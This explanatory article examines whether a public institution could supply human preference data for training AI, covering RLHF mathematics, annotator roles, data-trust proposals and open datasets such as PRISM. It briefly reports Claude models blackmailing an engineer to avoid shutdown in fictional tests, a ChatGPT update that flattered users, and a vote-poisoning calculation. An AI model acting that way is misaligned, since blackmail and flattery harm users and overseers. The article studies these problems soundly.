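# Designing a trusted public source of human feedback data for training AI

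## How human feedback data are made and used

Human feedback data are records of what people think of an AI system's answers. The most common kind is preference data, in which a person reads two or more responses to the same request and marks which is better, sometimes adding a rating or a reason. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need these records because a model trained only to predict the next word of existing text does not reliably follow instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) partly corrects this by training the model to give responses that people will probably prefer, based on their past choices.

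Developers keep most of their human feedback data to themselves. A public source would be an institution that collects preference data and shares them with all developers and researchers on equal terms. Nobody runs one at scale. Whether people could trust such a source depends partly on what happens to judgments after people make them.

### From a prompt to a trained model

The mathematical tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response advises the student to acknowledge the delay politely, explain it and name a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they are busy and let the professor deal with it. An annotator, the person who judges the responses, picks the polite one. This adds one record to the dataset: the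 prompt (the student's question), the chosen response and the rejected response.

Developers ask annotators to compare answers because that is easier than writing them, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. The way developers set up and record the comparison still affects the data. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave early annotators an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, then kept only which answer the annotator preferred, so a faint preference counted as much as a strong one. An answer labeled "chosen" may also be false or poor, because the annotator may have picked the less bad of two wrong answers.

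OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows the whole process at a real developer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, keeping those who did well on a screening test. The work had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained its existing model, GPT-3, to imitate them.
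2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. On these OpenAI trained a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score.
3. The main model produced responses to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. No human judged anything at this stage.

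The contractors then preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training with a reward model that extrapolated from a few dozen people's choices therefore had more effect on perceived quality than a hundredfold difference in size.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". They tested whether the preferences carried over to others by splitting the contractors into five groups and training reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups in training. The drop was small, but all the contractors had come through the same hiring process and more than 96% of the data was in English, so the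 test provides little evidence about people OpenAI would not have hired.

### The formula behind the reward model

Nobody tells a reward model what score a response deserves. Developers infer the scores from choices, usually with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has the score *r*(A) and response B the score *r*(B), the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that an annotator prefers A at

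$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference counts, so adding five points to both responses changes nothing.

Training needs a measure of error, called a loss. For one comparison with a chosen response *w* and a rejected response *l*, the loss is

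$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(w) - r(l)\big)$$

and the developer adjusts the reward model to make the average loss over all comparisons as small as possible.

Suppose the polite reply to the professor currently scores 1.5 and the rude one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that an annotator picks the polite reply is about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks the polite reply and 1.31 if they pick the rude one. Each judgment also pushes on the gap between the two scores, with a force equal to the probability the formula gave the opposite choice. Choosing the polite reply pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.27, while choosing the rude one pushes it narrower with a force of 0.73. Over many judgments, the pushes cancel when the predicted probability matches the share of annotators who chose the polite reply, so if 73 in 100 did, the gap stays at about 1.

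The score gap summarizes the votes of whoever happened to annotate, which explains much of what can go wrong with a shared dataset. A 60 to 40 split yields the same gap whether every annotator was nearly indifferent or two camps disagreed completely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert criticizes the underlying theory more strongly, saying that people's preferences change over time, depend on how a question is framed, can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and mix qualities such as honesty, tone and length that one number cannot separate.

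Once the reward model exists, the developer trains the main model to maximise, on average,

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response, π is the probability that the model in training gives that response, and π-ref is the same probability for the model before this stage. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and the constant β sets its size. Without the penalty, the model tends to drift towards unusual text that gets undeserved high scores because the reward model was not trained on anything like it.

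Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best possible model under the objective above has an exact formula. Read backwards, the formula expresses a response's reward through the model's own probabilities: β times the logarithm of π over π-ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is very expensive to compute. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels, and the loss becomes

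$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)}\right)$$

The developer can train the main model directly, in one stage, on records that each contain a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as effective as the older method. Both methods use the same records, so the choice between them hardly matters for a public source.

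### Who collects the data, and what they keep private

Most large developers buy annotation from specialist vendors. Lambert describes a smaller contract costing about half a million dollars and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries and much of the early data thrown away. Vendors favour big budgets and famous clients, and their standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data. Developers also want the annotated responses to come from the model they are currently training or a closely related one, which affects whether they would use a public source.

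The workers often know little about the work they are doing. A feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya who found work through Mercor, which has about 30,000 professionals active on its platform each week. She had to install monitoring software. Managers called the buyer only "the client", and nobody told her whose AI she was training or why. Her first project, which the company cancelled within days, was to write sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for a good answer. Her second was to rate chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. The workers are also not a cross-section of the people who use chatbots. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists them as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed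 writers, full-time workers with a side job, and new graduates with advanced degrees.

Users also supply feedback. Many chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and ChatGPT has at times shown two answers side by side and asked which is better. Arena, a website where visitors compare models, has turned such judgments into a business with annualised revenue of about 100 million dollars, according to Lambert. Users' conversations also go to paid reviewers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user seems to want, and rate and criticise several candidate replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal details but admits that some get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. A public source could not copy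 this method directly, because publishing the prompts would expose the people who wrote them.

Outsiders see very little of how human feedback data are made and used. Companies normally keep their instructions to annotators private. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them. Some developers publish a description of how their models should behave, but outsiders cannot check whether annotators followed it or whether the trained model reflects the annotators' choices.

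In his textbook chapter, Lambert goes further and states that, as of 2026, no open model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. In his lecture on the same material, he makes the safer claim that "very few" do. The chip company NVIDIA has released human judgments behind its open Nemotron models, most recently in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Lambert names that series as the best example in his lecture, and in the chapter he calls NVIDIA's recent datasets the largest of their kind. Whether NVIDIA's release counts as an exception depends on how much of the collection process "fully open" has to include. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published older preference datasets, but the models they sell are closed.

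### How far AI feedback has replaced people

Much of what developers now call preference data is made without human annotators. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a model, given two responses and some of the principles, picks the response that fits them better. The rest of the training is unchanged. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, reports that AI feedback has since become the default, largely because a human judgment costs from one dollar to more than ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. In a newer variant, the model grades answers against a rubric, which is a checklist for each prompt, instead of just picking the better response. Experts write some rubrics, as Katya did, and models generate others.

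Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either human or AI-labelled comparisons, spending the same amount on each. They priced a human comparison at 1.30 dollars, an estimate from an earlier project with crowdworkers, and an AI-labelled one at one or two cents. For helpfulness in conversation, most of the gains from AI-labelled data came within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data had almost no effect at that price, because 1,000 dollars bought only 769 examples. At 13,000 dollars, human data overtook the best AI-labelled result for two of the three models. For summarising text, human data never caught up, and mixing the two kinds did not help.

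This is good evidence about cost but weak evidence about whose preferences the models ended up with. An AI judge decided which model's answers were better. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons per task and agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other, but two researchers can't stand in for the public. The model that produced the training data labels labelled each pair 32 times and matched its own majority about nine times in ten, which shows only that it had a stable tendency. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias.

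Leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert, and some research finds that the best results come from sending hard cases to humans and the rest to a model. No study has mapped the right balance across all subjects. A public source in 2026 would be competing on volume with very cheap model-generated feedback, so the case for it would have to rest on knowing whose judgments it contains and how they were collected.

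### Four ways a public source could fail

The data could come from annotators who don't represent the public. Suppose 60% of the public would prefer response A to response B, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4 in A's favour. If the annotators come disproportionately from groups that prefer B, and only 45% of them choose A, the gap becomes 0.2 in B's favour. The reward model then ranks B above A, and a million more judgments from the same pool would only make this mistaken ranking look more certain.

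The right people could still give poor answers. Annotators hurry, misread, have no real opinion, or paste the question into a chatbot. If a fifth of them pick at random, the 60% becomes 58% and the gap shrinks to about 0.3, a tolerable loss. Errors that favor the same kind of response, such as a habit of choosing the longer one, do more harm because they do not cancel out.

Someone could deliberately manipulate the data, which researchers call poisoning. If 1,000 honest votes split 600 to 400 for response A over response B, an attacker needs 201 false votes to put B ahead, about 17% of the new total. Real datasets seldom hold that many votes on one pair, and a reward model generalises across similar pairs, so the number of false votes an attacker needs in practice has to be found by experiment.

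Finally, outsiders could capture the institution. A funder or government that wanted a particular result could influence which prompts annotators see, how the instructions define a good answer, whom the source recruits, or which data it releases. It would not need to alter any votes, so every published record would still be a person's honest choice.

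## Arguments for and against a shared public source

Whether a source has chosen its annotators well depends on what the annotators are for. A vendor's contractors do not represent the public, but that is a fault only if they were supposed to. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs that developers give annotators, usually without saying which one they mean. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to decide. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as representatives of a population with a right to settle the matter.

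### One political answer, three roles

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who won the 2020 US presidential election, an example Coyne also uses. The chatbot could answer that Joe Biden won (response A) or decline to take a position because the subject is politically controversial (response B). Of 1,000 annotators, 620 pick A and 380 pick B.

If the annotators' job is to extend the developer's judgment, the count measures only how well they do it. A developer whose policy is to stay out of such disputes would conclude that 620 people got it wrong. It would hire people likely to reproduce its decisions, check them against gold items (test questions with answers fixed in advance), drop those who kept failing, and overrule any majority it disagreed with. It would treat disagreement among annotators as noise and keep one label per pair. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI favoured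 applicants who agreed with its researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement.

A developer who wants evidence about a fact needs different people. The election result is a matter of record, so the developer should look for annotators who know about elections, and an error is a false belief. Majority voting makes sense here because of a theorem the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each of 101 annotators has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so adding misinformed people makes the result worse. But even a perfect panel could only confirm that A is true. Its knowledge of elections wouldn't settle whether a chatbot should state a disputed truth or stay out of the argument.

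Evidence about a community's preferences does bear on that choice. To collect it, the source needs annotators who mirror the population. An honest vote can't be wrong, because it only reports what that person prefers, but the estimate for the whole population can be. Coyne advises against using gold items or agreement scores to check this kind of data, because both punish honest dissent. That leaves open how to catch people who click at random. The source should also publish how the votes split between A and B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 62% preference for A corresponds to a score gap of about 0.5. If the source published only the winner, training would keep widening the gap, as if everyone had chosen A.

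Annotators with authority resemble what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". If a randomly chosen, representative group votes for an answer, the developer should have its chatbot give that answer because of the vote, even if the developer thinks the vote unwise. Errors are mostly procedural, such as including an ineligible person in the group. Majority rule is the usual way to combine the votes, but it must be justified as fair, and the votes of a group that always loses might deserve extra weight.

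Coyne treats this case as a matter of authority. He grants that the election had a winner, but argues that refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy. But if the vote had gone 620 to 380 the other way, the developer would have had to withhold a plain fact from everyone. Coyne allows that the representatives' discretion may have limits, but someone has to set those limits by some means other than the same vote.

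### Which role a public source can claim

A shared source would serve many developers with different policies, so it can't sensibly claim to extend any one developer's judgment. The only views its annotators could extend would be the institution's own, which is close to the definition of capture. The source could collect evidence about facts, but that requires experts, and commercial vendors already supply them.

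Evidence about what people prefer is much better suited to a shared public source. Vendors have little reason to recruit a cross-section of the public, and a source that publishes its sampling method and all its votes gives developers data they cannot easily buy.

Authority is harder to get. Coyne requires that the annotators be a random or representative selection of the population and that the developer agree to be bound by them. A public source could try to meet the first condition, but only the developer can meet the second, since anyone who downloads a dataset can ignore parts of it. Even the first condition relies on a contested view in political philosophy, that choosing people by lot gives them some standing to decide for everyone else.

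Of these roles, evidence and authority can support each other. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get at the truth and partly because of how courts pick them. Authority conflicts with extension, because choosing annotators who agree with the developer removes the independence that gave them authority. Coyne warns that developers may advertise one role while practising another. A company could train on a little public data, discard the votes it disliked, and then tell critics that the public had decided. Coyne compares this to laundering responsibility. A respected public source would make it easier.

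The role annotators play also depends on how the question is worded. "Which answer do you prefer?", "Would most people find this offensive?" and "Should a chatbot be able to say this?" produce three different datasets, even with identical prompts and responses. Coyne suspects that vague instructions partly explain why annotators so often disagree, since some guess at company policy while others give their own view. A public source would therefore have to publish the exact question with every vote. It would not have to cover every topic. Coyne would leave tone and style largely to developers, because the product is theirs, and consult the public on offensiveness and political controversy.

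### The proposal for a public data trust

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a national data trust with far more power than a shared archive. A trust is a legal arrangement in which a board manages an asset and must act only in the interests of the people it serves. This trust would manage training data, including human feedback as well as text and images from the internet. It would collect the data, give developers reasons to sign up, check that those who did trained only on its data, and negotiate the terms of use.

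The scheme is meant to let people negotiate over their data as a group. One person who withholds their data has no effect on a model and so cannot bargain. A body that controlled most of the useful data could demand audits of the finished models and a share of the revenue. The money would go into funds for the people whose work the models learned from or displaced. Canada already does something similar with cassettes and CDs, charging a levy and passing the money on to Canadian artists.

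To get human feedback, the trust would work with groups of crowdworkers and with hiring platforms such as Upwork, which would let each worker choose to place their judgments in the trust. Workers would gain bargaining power, but platforms might refuse for fear of losing business to competitors. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that a government could require all platforms to take part.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the trust would need a great deal of political will and money. They also warn that developers could lobby the government or corrupt board members, and that a ruling party could demand data for an intelligence agency's model or suppress inconvenient facts. They propose strict conflict-of-interest rules, outside oversight and independence like a central bank's, with part of the royalties funding the trust. Royalty funding would replace one dependence with another, because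 the trust would receive more money when AI companies sell more. The proposal also leaves gaps in the checks on what data developers trained on.

They also argued for setting up the trust early, because it would lose bargaining power if models learned to generate good training data. For feedback data, it is probably already too late, since a developer asked to pay royalties on human comparisons could use more AI feedback instead.

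Chan and colleagues would exempt data that make AI systems safer, including preference data about harmful answers, and release them to everyone without restrictions. This part of the proposal does not depend on bargaining power. Suppose a developer spends a million dollars on judgments that make chatbots less likely to help a poisoner. The public gets most of the benefit and the developer pays the whole cost, so each developer has a reason to spend too little and wait for others. Economists call this free-riding, and it is the standard case for public funding. That case is weaker if customers reward safer products enough to repay the developer, which Chan and colleagues say needs more study. Open release also lets outsiders look for mistakes in the data.

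### Who counts as the public

Any claim to represent the public raises the question of who the public is. After running a workshop on public feedback at Berkeley, Dai (2026) considered three answers in *Who is the public?*: the people who use AI, the people who take part in studies and polls, and anyone who wants to report something.

Users' conversations show what people do with chatbots in real life, but not why they asked or what happened afterwards. They also leave out people who are affected by AI but don't use it. In the election example, users might be the people who already trust a chatbot with such questions.

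Studies and polls can ask everyone the same questions, but the setting is artificial and the results depend on who agrees to take part. Dai notes that a typical academic study pays up to 10 dollars an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that workshop participants could not say how this affects who volunteers. Dai would not trust a poll result beyond its first significant figure, but thinks polls can still detect large differences. One speaker showed that AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. On questions where users and the public differ, a source that sampled only users would get the majority view wrong.

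The third group chooses its own subject. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which anyone affected by an AI product can report a bad experience, and an administrator looks for patterns over time. Its main example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and endorse conspiracy theories. OpenAI had missed the problem, but users complained on Twitter and the company withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions that seemed to come from ChatGPT, and OpenAI took no comparable public action. The delusions were harder to fix, but Dai and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's response also differed because the flattery was funny, affected everybody and spread easily.

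Another argument is based on an analogy with democracy. Citizens choose a government, then continue to judge it and can withdraw their consent. Similarly, asking the public once, before a model's release, is not enough.

Reports cannot replace a representative sample. If 5,000 people complain that a chatbot refused to discuss the 2020 election, nobody knows how many people were content with the refusal, or whether a campaign group organized the complaints. Reports are better than a sample for finding questions that nobody at the institution thought to ask. A public source could use reports to choose some of its prompts, then put those prompts to a representative sample. This would also give funders less control over which prompts annotators see.

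### Why preference data age

The strongest technical objection to a shared dataset is that its comparisons lose value as models improve. Lambert explains that developers want judgments of their own current models' responses, known as "on-policy" data, because each model family's responses have their own patterns. A reward model's scores are unreliable for responses unlike those it was trained on.

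Shared preference data can lose value as models improve. A public archive of a million comparisons made with chatbots from 2023 would include many pairs in which only one answer contains an obvious blunder. A reward model trained on these would learn to penalise blunders that current models seldom make, and would learn little about choosing between two competent answers. Developers deal with this by collecting new data repeatedly. Meta gathered preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, and Lambert says that data a team cannot use promptly often go stale. He also says that the need for on-policy data (data generated with the model being trained) "is not well documented", so nobody can reliably estimate how fast the value falls.

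A public source could keep its prompts and collect judgments on new responses every few months. It would then have to pay for judgments indefinitely rather than once, and its data would still be out of date, because developers most want judgments on models they have not yet released. A developer could give the source early access to such a model, but the developer would then be choosing which responses the public sees.

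Other kinds of human input last longer. Prompts stay useful, and according to Lambert, answers that people write themselves do not need to be on-policy. A judgment about whether chatbots should discuss disputed elections does not depend on any model's wording, so it stays valid until people's opinions change.

### Whether developers would want it

In 2022 two recent graduates spent about half a summer exploring whether to found an organisation that would supply human data to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. They interviewed about 15 of these researchers and dropped the idea. Nobody they interviewed called human data a key bottleneck worth going to great lengths to fix. Most customers of Surge AI, an existing vendor, were fairly satisfied. Researchers constantly revised their instructions and wanted to work closely with the people collecting the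 data. Large companies were building their own teams. The graduates thought that even in a good outcome, their organisation would have about ten staff after five years.

There were some signs of demand. One researcher's team would have paid about three times its current rate for much better data, and someone at OpenAI estimated that data collection took up 60% of one project team's effort. The founders concluded that most of this trouble was inherent in working with people, so a new supplier could not remove it.

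The market has since grown enormously, as they expected. The annotation company Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build large AI models, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. So there is no longer any doubt that there is enough business. The objection that vendors already serve developers well enough now looks stronger, since developers are paying them so much. Developers also still need quick revisions, which a public body with fixed procedures would handle badly.

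Developers now buy different kinds of data, too. 凤凰网 reports that companies found that chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were still unreliable, and have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics. Mercor has also bought a start-up that builds simulated software environments, where a model can learn by completing tasks instead of from people's opinions. Ordinary people's judgments of chat answers are at most a small part of this market. A public source would also not be much cheaper per judgment. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so an institution paying the same rates could save at most the remaining third.

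The 2022 decision is still only weak evidence against a public source. The founders were looking for customers who would pay for highly skilled work on private projects. Under the free-riding argument, developers would not pay enough for shared safety data even if everyone benefited from it, so both sides would predict a lack of eager buyers. The founders also worried that a non-profit can continue for years producing something nobody uses, whereas a company without customers closes. That worry does apply to a public source, which would need another test of usefulness, such as a published count of the models trained or evaluated with its data.

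### Written principles instead of votes

Developers can also shape a model's behaviour using few human comparisons. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that most of the models' safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of the models using tools or acting on their own, and that what the models learned from chat had not carried over to those situations.

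Anthropic first tried training the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted similar temptations. When an AI judge selected the transcripts, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting them with the preference model, Anthropic's version of a reward model, worked even worse. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a user on an ethical dilemma, cut the rate to about 1%. The most important step was having Claude rewrite the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

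These results count against a public source that collects only comparisons of chat answers, because such data may provide little information about how a model should act when it controls software. Human judgments of those actions might still be useful. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model failed because it was poorly calibrated for such situations, and they did not test a preference model trained on people's judgments of these situations.

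People still decide what the constitution says, but far fewer are involved. Coyne points out that an AI applying the constitution's principles extends the judgment of whoever wrote them, whether that is a company or a representative outside group. Anyone who thinks the public should have a say in how chatbots handle politics therefore has more reason to care about the principles than about individual comparisons. A public source could supply material for the principles, and OpenAI has already published some public input on how models should behave.

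One weakness of principles, compared with votes on real answers, is that they have to be interpreted. Most people might accept "be fair to both sides" but disagree about whether response B, the refusal to name the winner of an election, is fair. In practice, the AI applies whatever sense of fairness it learned in training. A public source could check the results by showing a sample of people the answers that a principle produced and asking whether those answers match what they meant by it.

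### Evaluation as a more modest purpose

That test is a form of evaluation, which avoids several of the objections. It always uses the current model's answers, so old data are less of a problem, and it works with any training method. It also needs fewer people than training does. A simple random sample of 1,000 people estimates a percentage to within about three points, while OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on far more than 1,000 comparisons.

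Evaluation conflicts with openness, however. A developer that can download the test can train on it, and the model's score then means little. For this reason, the trust proposed by Chan and colleagues would keep important evaluation data separate from training data. A public source would have to keep some of its questions private, at least until it had used them, and outsiders would need another way to check those questions in the meantime.

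Someone also has to act on the results. Dai and colleagues compare two American systems. The vaccine reporting system VAERS flags side effects that turn up more often than expected, and officials then investigate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a reply, but does not analyse the complaints itself. Academics have found troubling patterns in them, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from the database as a whole. A public source can't withdraw a faulty model as OpenAI did in 2025, but it could get developers to agree beforehand which results they would respond to, or rely on regulators and the press.

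### Questions that need evidence

The case for using public data in training depends on how much the choice of annotators changes the finished model. If a representative sample and a vendor's contractors would produce nearly the same reward model, legitimacy is the only remaining reason to pay for the sample. Researchers could test this by training two reward models on the same prompts and responses, one with each group's votes. They could also measure how quickly the data becomes outdated by training reward models on equal amounts of data from successive generations of models and testing each one on the newest responses.

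A pilot with real developers should test whether they would use the data, since companies can praise a free public resource without relying on it. Testing the claim to authority would require asking members of the public whether they accept a decision made by 1,000 randomly chosen strangers, and asking again after telling them that the decision went against their own view.

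## What existing open datasets show

Several companies and research groups have collected and published people's judgments of AI answers. None set out to found a lasting institution, but each had to make decisions that a public source would also face, including whom to ask, what to show them, how to catch careless work and what to release. Comparing two of these datasets rarely shows the effect of any one decision, because they usually differ in many ways at once. Only a few teams tested one choice while holding the rest fixed.

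### Paid workers and volunteers

Anthropic published one of the first large human feedback datasets in 2022, covering the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) counts 169,352 comparisons in it, all in English, from 115 people. Most came from 28 of them. Anthropic did not publish which person made which choice, so outsiders can't tell how much of the dataset reflects one busy annotator's taste, or remove that person's choices to see what changes.

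*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of chatbot conversations in 35 languages, then rated and ranked one another's work. Volunteers earned points for completing tasks and lost points when others marked their messages as spam. The site automatically removed a message once several people had flagged it. A "Trollboard" ranked users by the complaints and down-votes they received, so that a few moderators could find the worst offenders.

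Volunteers gave 461,292 quality ratings for the OpenAssistant Conversations dataset, but the organisers could not control who took part or which tasks they chose. So many people wrote opening prompts that the site had to choose among them by lottery, and 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations never got past the first message. A few enthusiasts contributed a large share of the data. Spanish was the second most common language, after English, because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicised the project. Most of the 270 contributors who answered a survey were men.

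### PRISM and who gets to choose

In late 2023, a team led from the University of Oxford collected feedback with much more attention to who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and paid them £9 an hour. Participants first answered a survey about their background and values, then had about six conversations with chatbots: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something that divides people where they live.

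Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each participant's opening message in 50 words or fewer. Participants rated every answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. They then continued the conversation with their favourite model. The published dataset contains 68,371 rated responses from 8,011 conversations.

Much of PRISM's support came from AI companies. Meta gave a grant, Microsoft paid for computing, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere were among those that supplied credits or access. Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation also contributed. MLCommons' *Introducing PRISM* reports that its engineers had to rebuild parts of their platform to handle so many people chatting at once, work that a public source would also have to fund. The companies' support did not obviously improve their models'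 results. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on the voting website Arena, while Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did better. But PRISM was a single study, and an institution that needed free access every year would have more to lose by annoying its donors.

For the UK and US, Kirk and colleagues asked Prolific for samples that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The samples were still somewhat skewed, and the researchers could only partly correct them. Zhang and colleagues count 473 people across the two countries as balanced on those three characteristics. In other countries, Kirk's team ran 33 separate national studies with quotas, so that the countries with the most Prolific users would not dominate. The full dataset still leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

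Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when one group picks the model that everyone has to use. They repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from each country's representative sample, as well as groups of 100 containing only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over. Each group chose the model with its highest average rating, and the researchers measured how well that model suited other people.

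Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. In the US, all-male groups generally chose worse for the population than mixed groups of the same size. All-white groups seemed to choose better than mixed ones for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not white. A developer looking only at the overall average would have missed the second effect. Even the most popular model in the US was the favourite in only 45% of the conversations where it appeared.

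This comes closer than any of the other projects to testing whether the choice of annotators matters. But the groups chose among finished models, and models trained on each group's votes might differ more or less than these did.

PRISM's rankings also depended on where people lived and what they talked about. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied a lot. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so two people seldom judged the same answers, and a model could rank lower in one region because people there asked harder questions.

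Kirk and colleagues linked every rating to a pseudonym and a detailed profile, which Anthropic had not done. Other researchers have since used those links to check how consistently people rated. The links also increase the risk that someone will identify a participant, particularly since many conversations concern religion, abortion or family.

### Why the candidate answers must differ

People can only express a preference between the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others would like a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, neither group can show which kind it wants, and a reward model can't learn this from their votes, however many are collected.

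To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues compared people's preferences with models' usual answers. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the country's adults on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. Participants saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four answers. The researchers had selected three of these to express different values, with one at each extreme and one in between. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3.

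Most prompts tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from an international survey of values. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression. A person's score on the first dimension was the average of their choices, with a traditional choice counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular one as 1. The second was scored the same way, from 0 for survival to 1 for self-expression.

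Then 21 models answered the same prompts in their own words, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which way each answer leaned. In every country, people's scores spread widely around the middle, but almost all of the models' English answers leaned both secular and self-expressive. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

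Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched 41% of human preferences. They counted a person as matched if the person scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two dimensions. The other 59% scored below every model on at least one dimension. The figure does not measure how often people would pick a model's answer.

It is also less exact than it looks, because each person's score on a dimension rests on about seven choices on average. If people had picked at random among the three varied answers, their scores would still have differed by about 0.15 either way. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, which removes some of the cases where people were happy with what a model normally produces. Neither problem explains why all 21 models leaned the same way while people centred on the middle.

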